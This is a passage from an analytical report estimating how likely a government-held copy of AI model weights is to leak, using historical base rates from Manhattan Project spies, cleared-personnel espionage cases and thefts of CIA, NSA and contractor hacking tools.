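Dean's 0.5 percent is also a share of people rather than a yearly rate, so the 63 percent would be the same whether the agency kept its copy for a day or for five years. This makes some sense, because several of the spies had their loyalties before they joined the project. Fuchs and Koval were already Soviet agents, and McNutt sought his job because Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy network, urged him to. If spies mostly arrive as new staff, the risk depends on how many people hold the posts over time. Suppose a fifth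 of the standard example's 200 people leave each year and the agency replaces them. About 400 people would then have file access at some point in the five years, and Dean's 0.5 percent would give an 87 percent chance that at least one was compromised.

The calculation also assumes that whether one person spies is independent of whether others do. This has some support, since Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos without knowing of one another's spying. But Rosenberg recruited both McNutt and Greenglass (his brother-in-law), and Seborer belonged to a spy ring with two of his brothers. The share of compromised staff could also vary between agencies. If it were zero at half of all agencies and 1 percent at the other half, the average would still be 0.5 percent, but the chance that an agency picked at random had at least one compromised staff member would fall from 63 to 43 percent.

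### How similar is a copy of the weights?

The project resembles a government-held copy in several ways. A capable foreign intelligence service badly wanted the secret. The work grew from little more than plans in late 1942 to its peak workforce 22 months later, so vetting was hurried. Wellerstein notes that the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests for name checks a month by 1942. Koval got through by leaving his Moscow engineering degree off his Army forms. The Army then assigned both him and Greenglass to the project by what Haynes calls sheer luck. The people who understood the bomb were concentrated in one place, as the administrators of a classified computer would be.

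The spies' motives are harder to apply to a modern case. Most of the spies acted out of sympathy for communism, usually volunteered, and were helping a country that was then an American ally. The KGB had much less success when it chose its own targets. It never made contact with any of the leading scientists Moscow first named, and Haynes describes 1941 to 1943 as barren years for the agency. A modern rival with fewer sympathisers among the staff would have to rely more on money or pressure, which might produce a much lower share of spies.

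Germany's failure supports the same conclusion. It had its own bomb programme and tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but OSTI reports that no German spy penetrated the project. The same workforce included at least seven Soviet sources. Part of the difference was that American counterintelligence gave Germany first priority, followed by Japan and Italy, with the Soviet Union fourth. An agency today would presumably watch most closely for the rivals most likely to want the weights, and it would have better records for vetting staff. Both are reasons to estimate below 0.5 percent, though the wartime record can't show how far below.

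The largest difference is in what a spy has to take. Fuchs could carry much of what he knew in his head. Dean says employees could probably also reproduce the research insights behind AI models from memory, and compares about one kilobyte of such secrets with about two terabytes of weights. Dean puts the ratio at around a million, but it is two billion. Nobody can memorise a weights file, so a compromised person would have to get it past whatever controls the agency has on copying. But they would not need to understand it. Fuchs was so damaging because he was one of the few people who thoroughly understood how the plutonium bomb worked, whereas an administrator who knew nothing about AI could give away a complete model.

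The 63 percent is therefore the chance that somebody with access is compromised, and the chance of a leak by this route is lower. If half of the compromised people got the file out, Dean's 0.5 percent would give a 39 percent chance of a leak in the standard example. If one in ten did, the chance would be 9.5 percent. The Manhattan Project is little help in choosing between those figures, because its spies never had to remove anything comparable to a weights file.

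## Spies and leakers among people with security clearances

The Manhattan Project can show what share of one workforce spied, but estimating a yearly rate requires a much larger population, including the many offices that never lost any secrets. The millions of Americans with security clearances are such a population. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Department of Defense set up after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker, keeps a database of those who betrayed the trust placed in them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people who committed espionage or related offences.

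### Who is in the data

The database includes cases that did not end in a conviction. Some people defected, died or killed themselves before a trial could finish, and the authorities quietly let others retire or discharged them from the military. The database also includes people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, such as mishandling documents, and unregistered foreign agents who collected information to pass on. Herbig relied on open sources and writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that have not been uncovered or made public.

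Herbig sorts the 209 by when they began, which puts 68 in the years up to 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 in 1990 or later. The offences fall into five types:

- classic espionage, or passing controlled national security information to a foreign government
- leaks of classified information to the press or public
- acting as an agent of a foreign government
- breaking export control laws
- economic espionage, or stealing trade secrets

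Of the 67 most recent offenders, 52 committed classic espionage. Seven of those 52 were leakers, whom Herbig counts under both leaking and classic espionage. Another 11 acted only as foreign agents, and four only violated export controls. Herbig classifies none of the 67 under economic espionage, although a developer's weights, when held by a government, are both a trade secret and a classified file.

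The count of leakers is probably the least complete. Between 2005 and 2009 the Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks, opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but indicted nobody. The number of leakers in the data therefore depends heavily on how willing prosecutors were to bring charges. Herbig also leaves out Edward Snowden because no court has tried him, which seems inconsistent with criteria that include defectors.

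The wartime atomic spies mostly volunteered out of sympathy for communism, and volunteering remained common after the Soviet Union collapsed. Of the 66 recent offenders whose route into spying is known, 39 volunteered and foreign intelligence services recruited 16. Money was the most common motive, at 28 percent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent, but 68 percent received no payment. An agency that watched only for staff in financial trouble would miss many of these people.

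### A rate per cleared person

The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives the official number of cleared people in 2015 as 4,249,053. If about 4.2 million people held clearances in each of the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, the total is 109 million person-years. Sixty-seven cases in that total is a rate of 0.61 per million person-years. At that rate, the chance of a case over the standard example's 1,000 person-years is 0.06 percent.

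The headcount is less reliable than it looks. Congress first required annual reports on clearances in an act for fiscal year 2010, so the figure for the first two decades is an assumption. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, and officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists attributed most of the later fall to the Defense Department's efforts to improve its data. Kyzer, of the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, reports that 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, but only 2.9 million were "in access", while the rest had clearances they weren't using.

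Newer figures may be no better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) rates 63 percent of the 305 clearance statistics it examined as inaccurate or incomplete. Those statistics included headcounts as well as processing times. Even so, using 2.9 million people instead of 4.2 million raises the rate only to 0.89 per million person-years, and using 5.1 million lowers it to 0.51.

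The choice of cases matters more, because 29 of the 67 held no clearance when they began. According to Herbig's list, 16 of these 29 passed unclassified information, such as reports on immigrant communities or technology under export control. Five worked through an accomplice who had, or used to have, access. Six had lost their access and relied on memory or on documents they had kept. One of these six, Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, kept technical data about a satellite control network when he retired and sold it to an undercover FBI agent. A departing administrator could keep a copy of a weights file in the same way.

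Nineteen of the 67 offenders, or 28 percent, passed nothing before the authorities intercepted them. The table below excludes the people without clearances and assumes that the same share of the rest passed nothing.

| Cases counted | Number | Cleared people | Cases per million person-years | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who began in 1990 or later | 67 | 4.2 million | 0.61 | 0.061% |
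| Held a clearance | 37 | 4.2 million | 0.34 | 0.034% |
| Held a clearance and passed information | About 27 | 4.2 million | 0.25 | 0.025% |
| Held a clearance and passed information, compared only with people in access | About 27 | 2.9 million | 0.36 | 0.036% |

The figures in all four rows are far below the 63 percent that Dean's assumption about compromised staff gives for the standard example. Part of the gap exists because a compromised person may never manage to take anything. But most of it probably comes from averaging over millions of people who have nothing a foreign service would badly want. A clerk with a Secret clearance who sees shipping schedules counts as much in that average as someone who runs a classified computer.

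Herbig's figures support that explanation. Of the 37 offenders with clearances, 26 had Top Secret and 11 had Secret. The official count was 1.36 million people with Top Secret clearances and about 2.89 million with lower ones. Assuming those counts held for all 26 years, there were 0.74 cases per million person-years at Top Secret and 0.15 below it, a fivefold difference. Closer monitoring of people with Top Secret clearances may account for some of the difference.

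The concentration could be much stronger among people with the most valuable secrets. Suppose that 1 percent of cleared people, or 42,000, accounted for half of the 67 cases. Their rate would be 31 per million person-years, and the chance in the standard example would be 3 percent, 50 times the 0.06 percent calculated from the rate for all cleared people. Nobody has measured that concentration, so the overall rate could greatly understate the risk from people with the most valuable secrets.

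Spying and leaking continued after 2015. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news site a classified report in 2017. The FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, in 2021 for trying to sell submarine reactor designs, and Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked documents about Israeli strike plans in 2024. But a full count up to 2026 would probably change the rate very little. Eleven more years with 4.2 million clearance holders add 46 million person-years. With no new cases at all, the rate would fall from 0.61 to 0.43 per million person-years. Doubling it would take about 124 new cases, or 11 a year, compared with 2.6 a year in Herbig's data.

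### People who could take everything

Most leakers in Herbig's data disclosed a limited amount of information. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, mailed a printout with the names of 551 detainees to a civil rights lawyer, and Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, discussed an intelligence report with a journalist. A complete set of weights is more like the huge collections of files that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden took.

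Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents, including diplomatic cables and military logs, and sent them to the website WikiLeaks. Herbig blames lax security at the base, where Manning accessed data she was not authorised to see, and officers who sent her to Iraq despite their doubts about her behaviour. Snowden was a system administrator working for the NSA through a contractor. He downloaded an estimated 1.7 million documents, apparently starting in April 2012, and gave material to journalists the following year.

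In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an information technology specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for sharing classified documents with an online chat group. His job resembled that of someone with access to the weights file, so his case is evidence about whether such a person would leak. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could remove a very large file, because he typed out and photographed documents.

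The number of system administrators matters more than the total number of clearances because administrators can reach stored files directly. An agency might have 5,000 cleared staff, 200 of whom have file access. Clearing another 5,000 analysts who only type questions into the model would double the number of cleared people without adding anyone who can copy the weights. Hiring 200 more administrators instead would raise the number of cleared people by only 4 percent but double the exposure, from 200 to 400 person-years of file access per year.

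Job titles are only a rough guide to who has file access. An agency that counted only its official administrators would have missed Manning, who was not one, and might have underestimated how much Snowden could reach. The NSA suspended the clearances of three employees for letting Snowden use their digital credentials, though he denies tricking colleagues into it. The 200 people in the standard example should therefore include anyone who could get to the weights because of weak controls.

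Clearance statistics do not show how many people have administrators' access, so calculating a rate for this group requires guessing its size. The next table uses guesses of 20,000 and 200,000 people and covers the 26 years from 2001 to 2026. Starting with Manning's leak in 2010 would inflate the rate, because the period would begin with a leak.

| Group | People | Cases | Cases per million person-years | Standard example |
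|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Top Secret clearances | 1.36 million | 3 (Manning, Snowden, Teixeira) | 0.08 | 0.008% |
| Administrators, high guess | 200,000 | 2 (Snowden, Teixeira) | 0.38 | 0.04% |
| Administrators, low guess | 20,000 | 2 (Snowden, Teixeira) | 3.8 | 0.4% |

An estimate based on two cases has a wide margin of error. With 20,000 administrators, the Jeffreys method gives a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 10.6 cases per million person-years, or a 0.1 to 1.1 percent chance for the standard example. Joshua Schulte, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho also took large amounts of CIA or NSA material, including hacking tools. Counting all three as people with similar access would raise the total to five and the estimated chance to about 1 percent.

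These figures don't show that administrators are less trustworthy than other cleared people. At Herbig's overall rate of 0.61 cases per million people a year, 100,000 administrators would produce 1.6 cases in 26 years, close to the two in the table. With only 20,000 administrators, the expected number would be 0.3, and two cases would suggest a rate about six times the average. The clearest difference between administrators and other cleared people is how much material one person can take.

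An agency would have more chance of noticing someone copying model weights than copying the files Manning took, because the weights are larger. Herbig describes Manning's files in gigabytes, while Dean puts a set of weights at about two terabytes. Agencies have also tightened their controls. After Manning's leak, the US government required every federal agency to develop a programme to monitor and audit its staff's use of computer systems. Snowden downloaded his files after that order, so the requirement alone was not enough to prevent another leak.

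None of the three was working for a foreign intelligence service when they leaked. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to see what they had found, and Teixeira was sharing secrets with online friends. Their cases are therefore most relevant to the risk that an insider copies the weights and publishes them, such as an administrator who believes powerful models should be open to everyone. An administrator who secretly gave the weights to a foreign intelligence service would be less likely to appear in the table.

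### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

Grimes estimates leak rates for exposed secrets using a model in which p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year. If N people know the secret, the chance that none of them exposes it in a year is (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N as the yearly leak rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − exp(−tφ).

With Grimes's even chance of exposure after six years, φ for the NSA's surveillance programme is ln 2/6, or 0.116 per year. Spreading that over 30,000 people gives p = 4.09 per million. The same method gives the following results for all three of Grimes's cases:

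| Secret | People counted | Years | Person-years | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA mass surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 |
| Faulty FBI forensic work | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 |

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it had become an effective treatment. Grimes counts the years from 1947 to 1972 and, lacking historical staff figures, uses the service's modern number of officers. The first two rates are close only because headcount multiplied by duration happens to give a similar total in both cases.

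Grimes uses the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, which is nearly seven times Herbig's 0.61 in a million. At that rate, a secret known to 200 people would take about 63 years to reach a 5 percent chance of exposure, compared with about 13 months at the FBI rate. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, converts the lower rate into a weekly one but adds no new cases to test it.

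The formula is also flawed for large groups. It uses the probability of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks, so φ can never exceed one per year. For a faked Moon landing involving NASA's 411,000 workers, p × N is 1.68 expected leaks per year, but φ is only 0.81. The model therefore predicts 3.7 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, when the correct figure is 1.8 years. For 200 people the two methods agree almost exactly, so the flaw does not affect the standard example.

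Readers found the error that led to the published correction. Three days after the paper appeared, a commenter called nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared its falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's correction did not change the results for groups of constant size, such as the standard example's group of 200. Another commenter objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

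The bias from studying only exposed secrets could be large. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody knows how many comparable secrets never came out. If nine other programmes the same size as the NSA programme that leaked had stayed secret for the same six years, the rate would be one leak per 1.8 million person-years instead of one per 180,000. The standard example's chance would then fall from 0.6 to 0.06 percent. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but considers the other assumptions cautious enough to outweigh it, and notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate quickly came to light. But Watergate is also an exposed secret, so using it as evidence introduces the same bias.

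Grimes's generous headcounts bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because they lower the rate per person. Hagen makes the same objection to the Moon landing estimate, suggesting that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a hoax. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. There is no reason to expect the errors in the headcounts to cancel the bias from studying only exposed secrets.

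Ross observes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. A foreign intelligence service and one administrator could form such a conspiracy to steal weights. In Grimes's model, a secret fails only when the public learns of it, so even a perfectly calibrated version would miss a theft that both parties kept quiet.

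## Hacking tools stolen from the CIA, the NSA and a contractor

Unlike most people with security clearances, those who build hacking tools for the CIA and the NSA handle material that a foreign intelligence service would go to great lengths to obtain. These tools are programs for breaking into computers, and many of the most valuable use zero-days, which are flaws that the maker of the target software doesn't yet know about. Both agencies lost large collections of tools in the 2010s, and a defence contractor lost several more in the 2020s.

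These tools are more like model weights than any other secrets that governments are known to have lost. They are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals, and anyone with a copy can use it without help from the agency that made it. The agencies keep them on restricted networks that a fairly small number of skilled staff can access, and rival intelligence services badly want them.

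Two differences suggest that agencies lose hacking tools more easily than they would lose weights. To use a tool, an agency has to send it onto somebody else's machine, where the target may capture it, while a model can do all its work inside the agency's own building. A single tool is also worth stealing, whereas the theft of part of a weights file does not count as a leak under the definition used here. On the other hand, an agency can make a stolen tool less useful by telling the software's maker about the flaw it exploits. According to the timeline in Itkin and Cohen's *The Story of Jian* (2021), Microsoft fixed a first round of flaws behind the NSA's tools a month before the largest batch became public. No such fix exists for stolen weights, so they would stay valuable to a thief for longer.

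### The CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools and began to publish material about them under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (17 October 2017), which is public only in redacted form, called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016 from the network where the Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its tools.

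The top of that range is about 190 times the bottom. The Task Force couldn't narrow it because the network didn't monitor what users did and had no robust audit of its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not separated from one another, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Yet the CIA had certified the network, which met all the agency's requirements at the time. A similar certificate for a machine that stores model weights would therefore be weak evidence that the weights were safe.

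The CIA protected its main office network much better than its development network. The development network was a "mission system", meaning that a working unit ran it for its own purposes, largely outside the control of the central IT staff. A computer that runs a frontier model for a group of analysts or weapons scientists could easily end up in the same category. The agency's routine security reviews concentrated on "privileged users" of the office network and left out privileged users of mission systems and developers with extraordinary access, so they would be a poor guide to who has file access.

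The thief was Joshua Schulte, a developer who had also been a temporary administrator of one of the servers. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he quarrelled with a colleague, moved to another branch, and then restored his own administrator rights to a project he had left. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered the developers' administrator rights removed. But he had kept a means of access, and on 20 April 2016 he copied the files. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for how the agency had treated him.

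Schulte had sent the files to WikiLeaks by 5 May 2016, and WikiLeaks made 26 disclosures from them between March and November 2017. The CIA took 321 days to discover the theft, and did so only because WikiLeaks published. The Task Force wrote that the agency might otherwise still have been unaware of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported that even after three trials, the judge who sentenced Schulte expected that nobody would ever know the full extent of the damage.

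### Whether a large file is harder to steal

WikiLeaks had published material from two parts of the network, a store of source code called Stash and a collaboration platform called Confluence. The Task Force thought WikiLeaks had everything in both. But it judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, which contained the final version of every tool and its source code.

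It gave three reasons for thinking the Gold folder wasn't taken: the folder was better protected, its several terabytes were harder to export, and WikiLeaks was still publishing from Stash even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. The Justice Department later said that Schulte copied the "entire" development archives, which seems to contradict this. Both accounts could be true if the archives were backups of Stash and Confluence and didn't include Gold, but that is a guess.

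Dean estimates that a set of frontier weights takes up about two terabytes, somewhat less than the Gold folder, so it is mildly encouraging that the folder apparently wasn't stolen. But the folder was also better protected, and nobody can tell whether its size or its protection stopped Schulte, or whether he even tried to take it. The judgement was also only about what WikiLeaks possessed.

Other evidence suggests that size is a weak barrier. A reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) quotes commentary on the trial that describes Schulte checking that one terabyte of data had transferred properly. That is half of Dean's figure, and Schulte apparently moved it within about two weeks. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, accumulated up to 50 terabytes of government documents over two decades, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced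 to 9 years for theft of government info*. That averages at most 2.5 terabytes a year, a rate that would reach two terabytes in under ten months.

A large file is easier to notice only if the agency is watching for large transfers, and the CIA's development network wasn't set up to do that. With good monitoring, size could be a serious obstacle, particularly because a thief interrupted halfway through copying a weights file has failed, whereas Martin could have stopped on any day in twenty years and still had a valuable collection. The record supports lowering the estimated chance of a leak somewhat for file size at a well-monitored site, but very little at a site like the CIA's.

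### Three losses at the NSA

Martin worked for at least seven companies between 1993 and 2016 as a contractor at several agencies. The Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* states that he took classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016 and kept it in his house and car. Officials never found proof that he had shared any of it, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). Prosecutors argued that this was only partly reassuring, because the government often has to treat such material as compromised and may have to change or abandon whole programmes.

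Nghia Pho was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Between 2010 and March 2015, he took home Top Secret material on paper and in digital form. A court sentenced him to 66 months in prison. A prosecutor quoted in the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* said that the NSA had to abandon important initiatives because of what he did.

Pho's material probably reached a foreign state. Krebs on Security (2017) cited published reports that US intelligence officials believed hackers working for the Russian government had stolen it from his home computer. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* reports that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab denied involvement and found that the computer was infected with a backdoor sold on Russian criminal forums. If so, more than one outsider could have had access. The NSA's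 own network may have remained secure throughout, since the files were already on a computer the agency did not control.

The third loss became public in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction tools from the "Equation Group", the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to be part of the NSA. The group released more tools over the following months, ending with a large batch in April 2017. One of these tools, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide that May.

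Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. In September 2016, according to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Security Affairs, summarising the same reporting, wrote that the mistake happened about three years earlier and that the NSA knew of it but did not warn the companies whose products were at risk. According to Dark Reading's *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (2016), the agency kept quiet because its sensors had detected no misuse of the tools.

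This theory is plausible but incomplete. Itkin and Cohen date one of the main toolsets in the April 2017 batch to 2013, which fits a loss around then. But investigators were already working on the theory months before that batch appeared, so it may explain only the first release.

### Foreign groups that had the tools early

Foreign hackers had some NSA tools well before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Itkin and Cohen found that Jian, a program that the Chinese hacking group APT31 used to gain full control of Windows computers, was a copy of an NSA tool called EpMe. The copy contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw that the tool exploited. That code made sense in EpMe, which shared a module with another tool that did work on Windows 2000, but the Chinese developers had no reason to write it themselves.

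A timestamp in Jian dates from October 2014, almost two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. The group could have captured them while the NSA was attacking a Chinese target, picked them up on a third party's network that it was also watching, or broken into the NSA's own attack infrastructure. A model copy that stays on one classified machine would not be exposed to the first two risks.

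Another Chinese group, Buckeye, used a variant of an NSA backdoor against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium on 31 March 2016. Symantec's *Buckeye* suggests that the group rebuilt the tool from network traffic it had recorded during an NSA attack. The report considers this more likely than a theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider. The group never used the NSA's software for managing such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them.

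Neither case clearly belongs in a count of thefts from an agency's network. Buckeye probably didn't steal a file, and APT31 may have obtained EpMe through the same loss that later supplied the Shadow Brokers. Counting Jian separately would raise the number of losses in the 2010s from four to five, but there is little evidence that it was a separate loss.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Peter Williams, who had earlier worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, sold at least eight components of these tools, starting in April 2022, to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, and a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. According to the Justice Department's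 *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Despite this, Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that someone with legitimate access took the code without triggering an alert. The company did not learn that a foreign broker had its software until October 2024, about 30 months after the first sale, and it probably found out from the FBI.

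Williams then oversaw the employee who ran the internal inquiry. The employee concluded that the only person who had compromised the network was a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Williams agreed to another sale in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents about the theft. He confessed that August.

US officials said that the buyer, Operation Zero, resold some of the tools to at least one other unauthorised user. In 2026, two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had helped to build Coruna, an iPhone hacking toolkit that criminals and foreign spies were using, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that nobody has established how Coruna got out. Williams may have leaked it too, but if somebody else did, Trenchant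 had two separate losses.

### From four losses to a rate

Schulte, Martin, Pho and the Shadow Brokers account for four losses between 2010 and 2019. If we count only the CIA and the NSA, the exposure is 2 × 10 = 20 agency-years and the rate is 4/20, or 0.2 losses per agency-year. The standard example has 5 agency-years, so the expected number of leaks is 1 and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 percent. With only four events, the Jeffreys method gives a 90 percent range of 34 to 88 percent for that chance. Dean's assumption about compromised staff also gave 63 percent, but the two calculations share no data, so the match is a coincidence.

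The 20 agency-years cover only agencies known to have lost tools, so the figure has the same bias as Grimes's leak rates. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, points out that the FBI and many other US agencies also want hacking tools, and allied governments have their own agencies that use them. If five agencies held comparable collections throughout the decade, the exposure is 50 agency-years, the rate is 0.08 per agency-year, and the standard example's chance of a leak is 33 percent.

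The number five is a guess. An agency with a few purchased tools is a less attractive target than the NSA, so counting it as a full agency may make the rate too low. The other three agencies could also have had thefts they never noticed or announced.

The estimate also depends on the choice of decade, and the 2010s stand out only because of these losses. If the CIA and the NSA have lost no more tools since, extending the period to the end of 2026 raises their exposure to 34 agency-years and lowers the chance from 63 to 44 percent. The period could also start earlier, because Martin began taking material in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998 through 2019 gives 44 agency-years and a 37 percent chance.

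How many losses to count is equally open to argument:

| Losses counted | Number | Chance with 20 agency-years | Chance with 50 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 63% | 33% |
| All except Martin | 3 | 53% | 26% |
| Only Schulte and the Shadow Brokers, leaving out material taken home | 2 | 39% | 18% |
| Schulte, with the NSA's three losses as one | 2 | 39% | 18% |
| Schulte alone | 1 | 22% | 9.5% |

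Martin and Pho both took material home, but nobody is known to have received anything from Martin, so his case is one of mishandling. If he had taken a weights file, the agency would have lost control of it for years, but it might never have leaked to an outsider. Pho's case counts as a leak if the reports about Russian hackers are right. Unless one doubts those reports, it makes more sense to exclude Martin alone than to exclude both.

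The NSA's losses may not be independent either. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019) reports that Martin was suspected of being the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* reports that the tools Pho took were likely among those the Shadow Brokers published. But this overlap is weak evidence of a common source, because two people in the same organisation can easily lose copies of the same tool. If the theory about a forgotten remote computer is right, the Shadow Brokers' tools came from neither man.

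That theory would be a reason to leave out the Shadow Brokers. An agency that keeps a model on its own classified machine has no reason to leave the weights on someone else's computer, although one that installs models on equipment in the field might. Excluding both Martin and the Shadow Brokers leaves two losses, Schulte and Pho. Excluding Martin and counting Pho and the Shadow Brokers as one loss also gives two. Since several reasonable judgements lead to the same number, two is a better count than four, and it puts the standard example at 18 to 39 percent. Chance variation widens that range further, because two losses in 20 agency-years are compatible with anything from 13 to 75 percent.

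A modest allowance for file size is easier to defend than excluding Schulte's theft altogether. If size would have stopped half of such thefts, the range of 18 to 39 percent would fall to between 9.5 and 22 percent. The argument for excluding Schulte is that an agency would protect weights as well as the CIA protected the Gold folder. But the best evidence that the folder was not stolen is a judgement made with moderate confidence, and it would be odd to discard the CIA's largest data loss on that basis.

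### Contractors and headcounts

Whether the Williams case belongs in the record depends on who runs the machines that store the weights. If the copy is on a contractor's classified cloud, the case is at least as relevant as Schulte's. Uren describes L3Harris as in some sense "inside the tent", with strict security procedures already in place, and considers the case almost as serious as a leak from an agency in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren also thinks secrets are arguably less likely to leak from the agencies themselves.

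If the estimate includes Williams, it must also include the other contractors that make such tools and have no known losses. His eight components should count as one loss because one person took them all, which raises the total from four losses to five. The CIA and the NSA have 34 agency-years from 2010 to 2026. In 2018, L3Harris bought the companies that became Trenchant, which adds nine years if Trenchant is the only contractor in the record. Five losses in 43 years give a 44 percent chance for the standard example. If there were ten similar contractors over those nine years, the total would be 124 years and the chance would be 18 percent. No public list of such companies exists, so the 18 percent figure could be well off in either direction.

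Schulte, Martin and Pho were all insiders, so person-years may suit their cases better than agency-years. Neither agency has published how many people could reach its hacking tools. If 2,000 people at each agency could, the four losses happened over 2 × 2,000 × 10 = 40,000 person-years, a rate of 100 per million person-years. The standard example has 1,000 person-years, so its chance of a leak would be 9.5 percent. That chance would be 33 percent if the number at each agency were 500, and 3.9 percent if it were 5,000.

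Even the lowest of those rates, 40 per million person-years, is about ten times the higher rate for administrators in the clearance records. This supports the suspicion that spying and leaking are concentrated among people with the most valuable files. The 63 percent also partly reflects the size of the NSA and the CIA.

### Did the agencies learn from their losses?

An agency could object that these losses happened under rules that no longer apply, and there is some support for this. The Task Force wrote that activity monitoring was not required on the CIA's mission systems "at that time", which implies that the requirement had changed by October 2017. It also recommended extra protection for hacking tools, including physical and logical separation and strict limits on access. If the CIA had separated its tools this way in 2016, Schulte would probably have been able to take much less.

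The evidence from before 2017 is less encouraging. The Task Force admitted that, after "successive breaches" at other agencies, the CIA knew safeguards were necessary but installed them too slowly. Martin kept taking material for three years after Snowden's disclosures. Emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018) reports that a year after the NSA discovered Pho, Reality Winner could still plug a thumb drive into a Top Secret computer at Fort Meade, the agency's headquarters.

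Even in October 2017, seven months after WikiLeaks' announcement, the Task Force thought that the CIA would not notice a quiet theft of the vast majority of data on its mission systems. Williams's thefts, the most recent evidence, began five years after Vault 7 at a company whose whole business was the kind of tool that Schulte had stolen. Trenchant is a different organization from the CIA, but so is any ministry or laboratory that would be receiving its first set of weights. The recipient would have to learn from other people's losses, which the CIA was slow to do.

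If no tools were stolen from the CIA or the NSA after 2019, that would be stronger evidence of a lower theft rate than any list of new rules. The two agencies had 14 agency-years between them from 2020 to 2026. At the old rate of 0.2 thefts per agency-year, the expected number of thefts would be 2.8, and the chance of none would be only 6 percent. At half that rate, the chance of none would be 25 percent. An absence of thefts would therefore mean that the rate has probably fallen, and halving it would reduce the chance of a leak in the standard example from 63 to 39 percent. But if the rate had stayed the same and half of the thefts were still unknown, the chance of hearing about none would also be 25 percent.

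## The 2015 personnel-records breach and break-ins to agency networks

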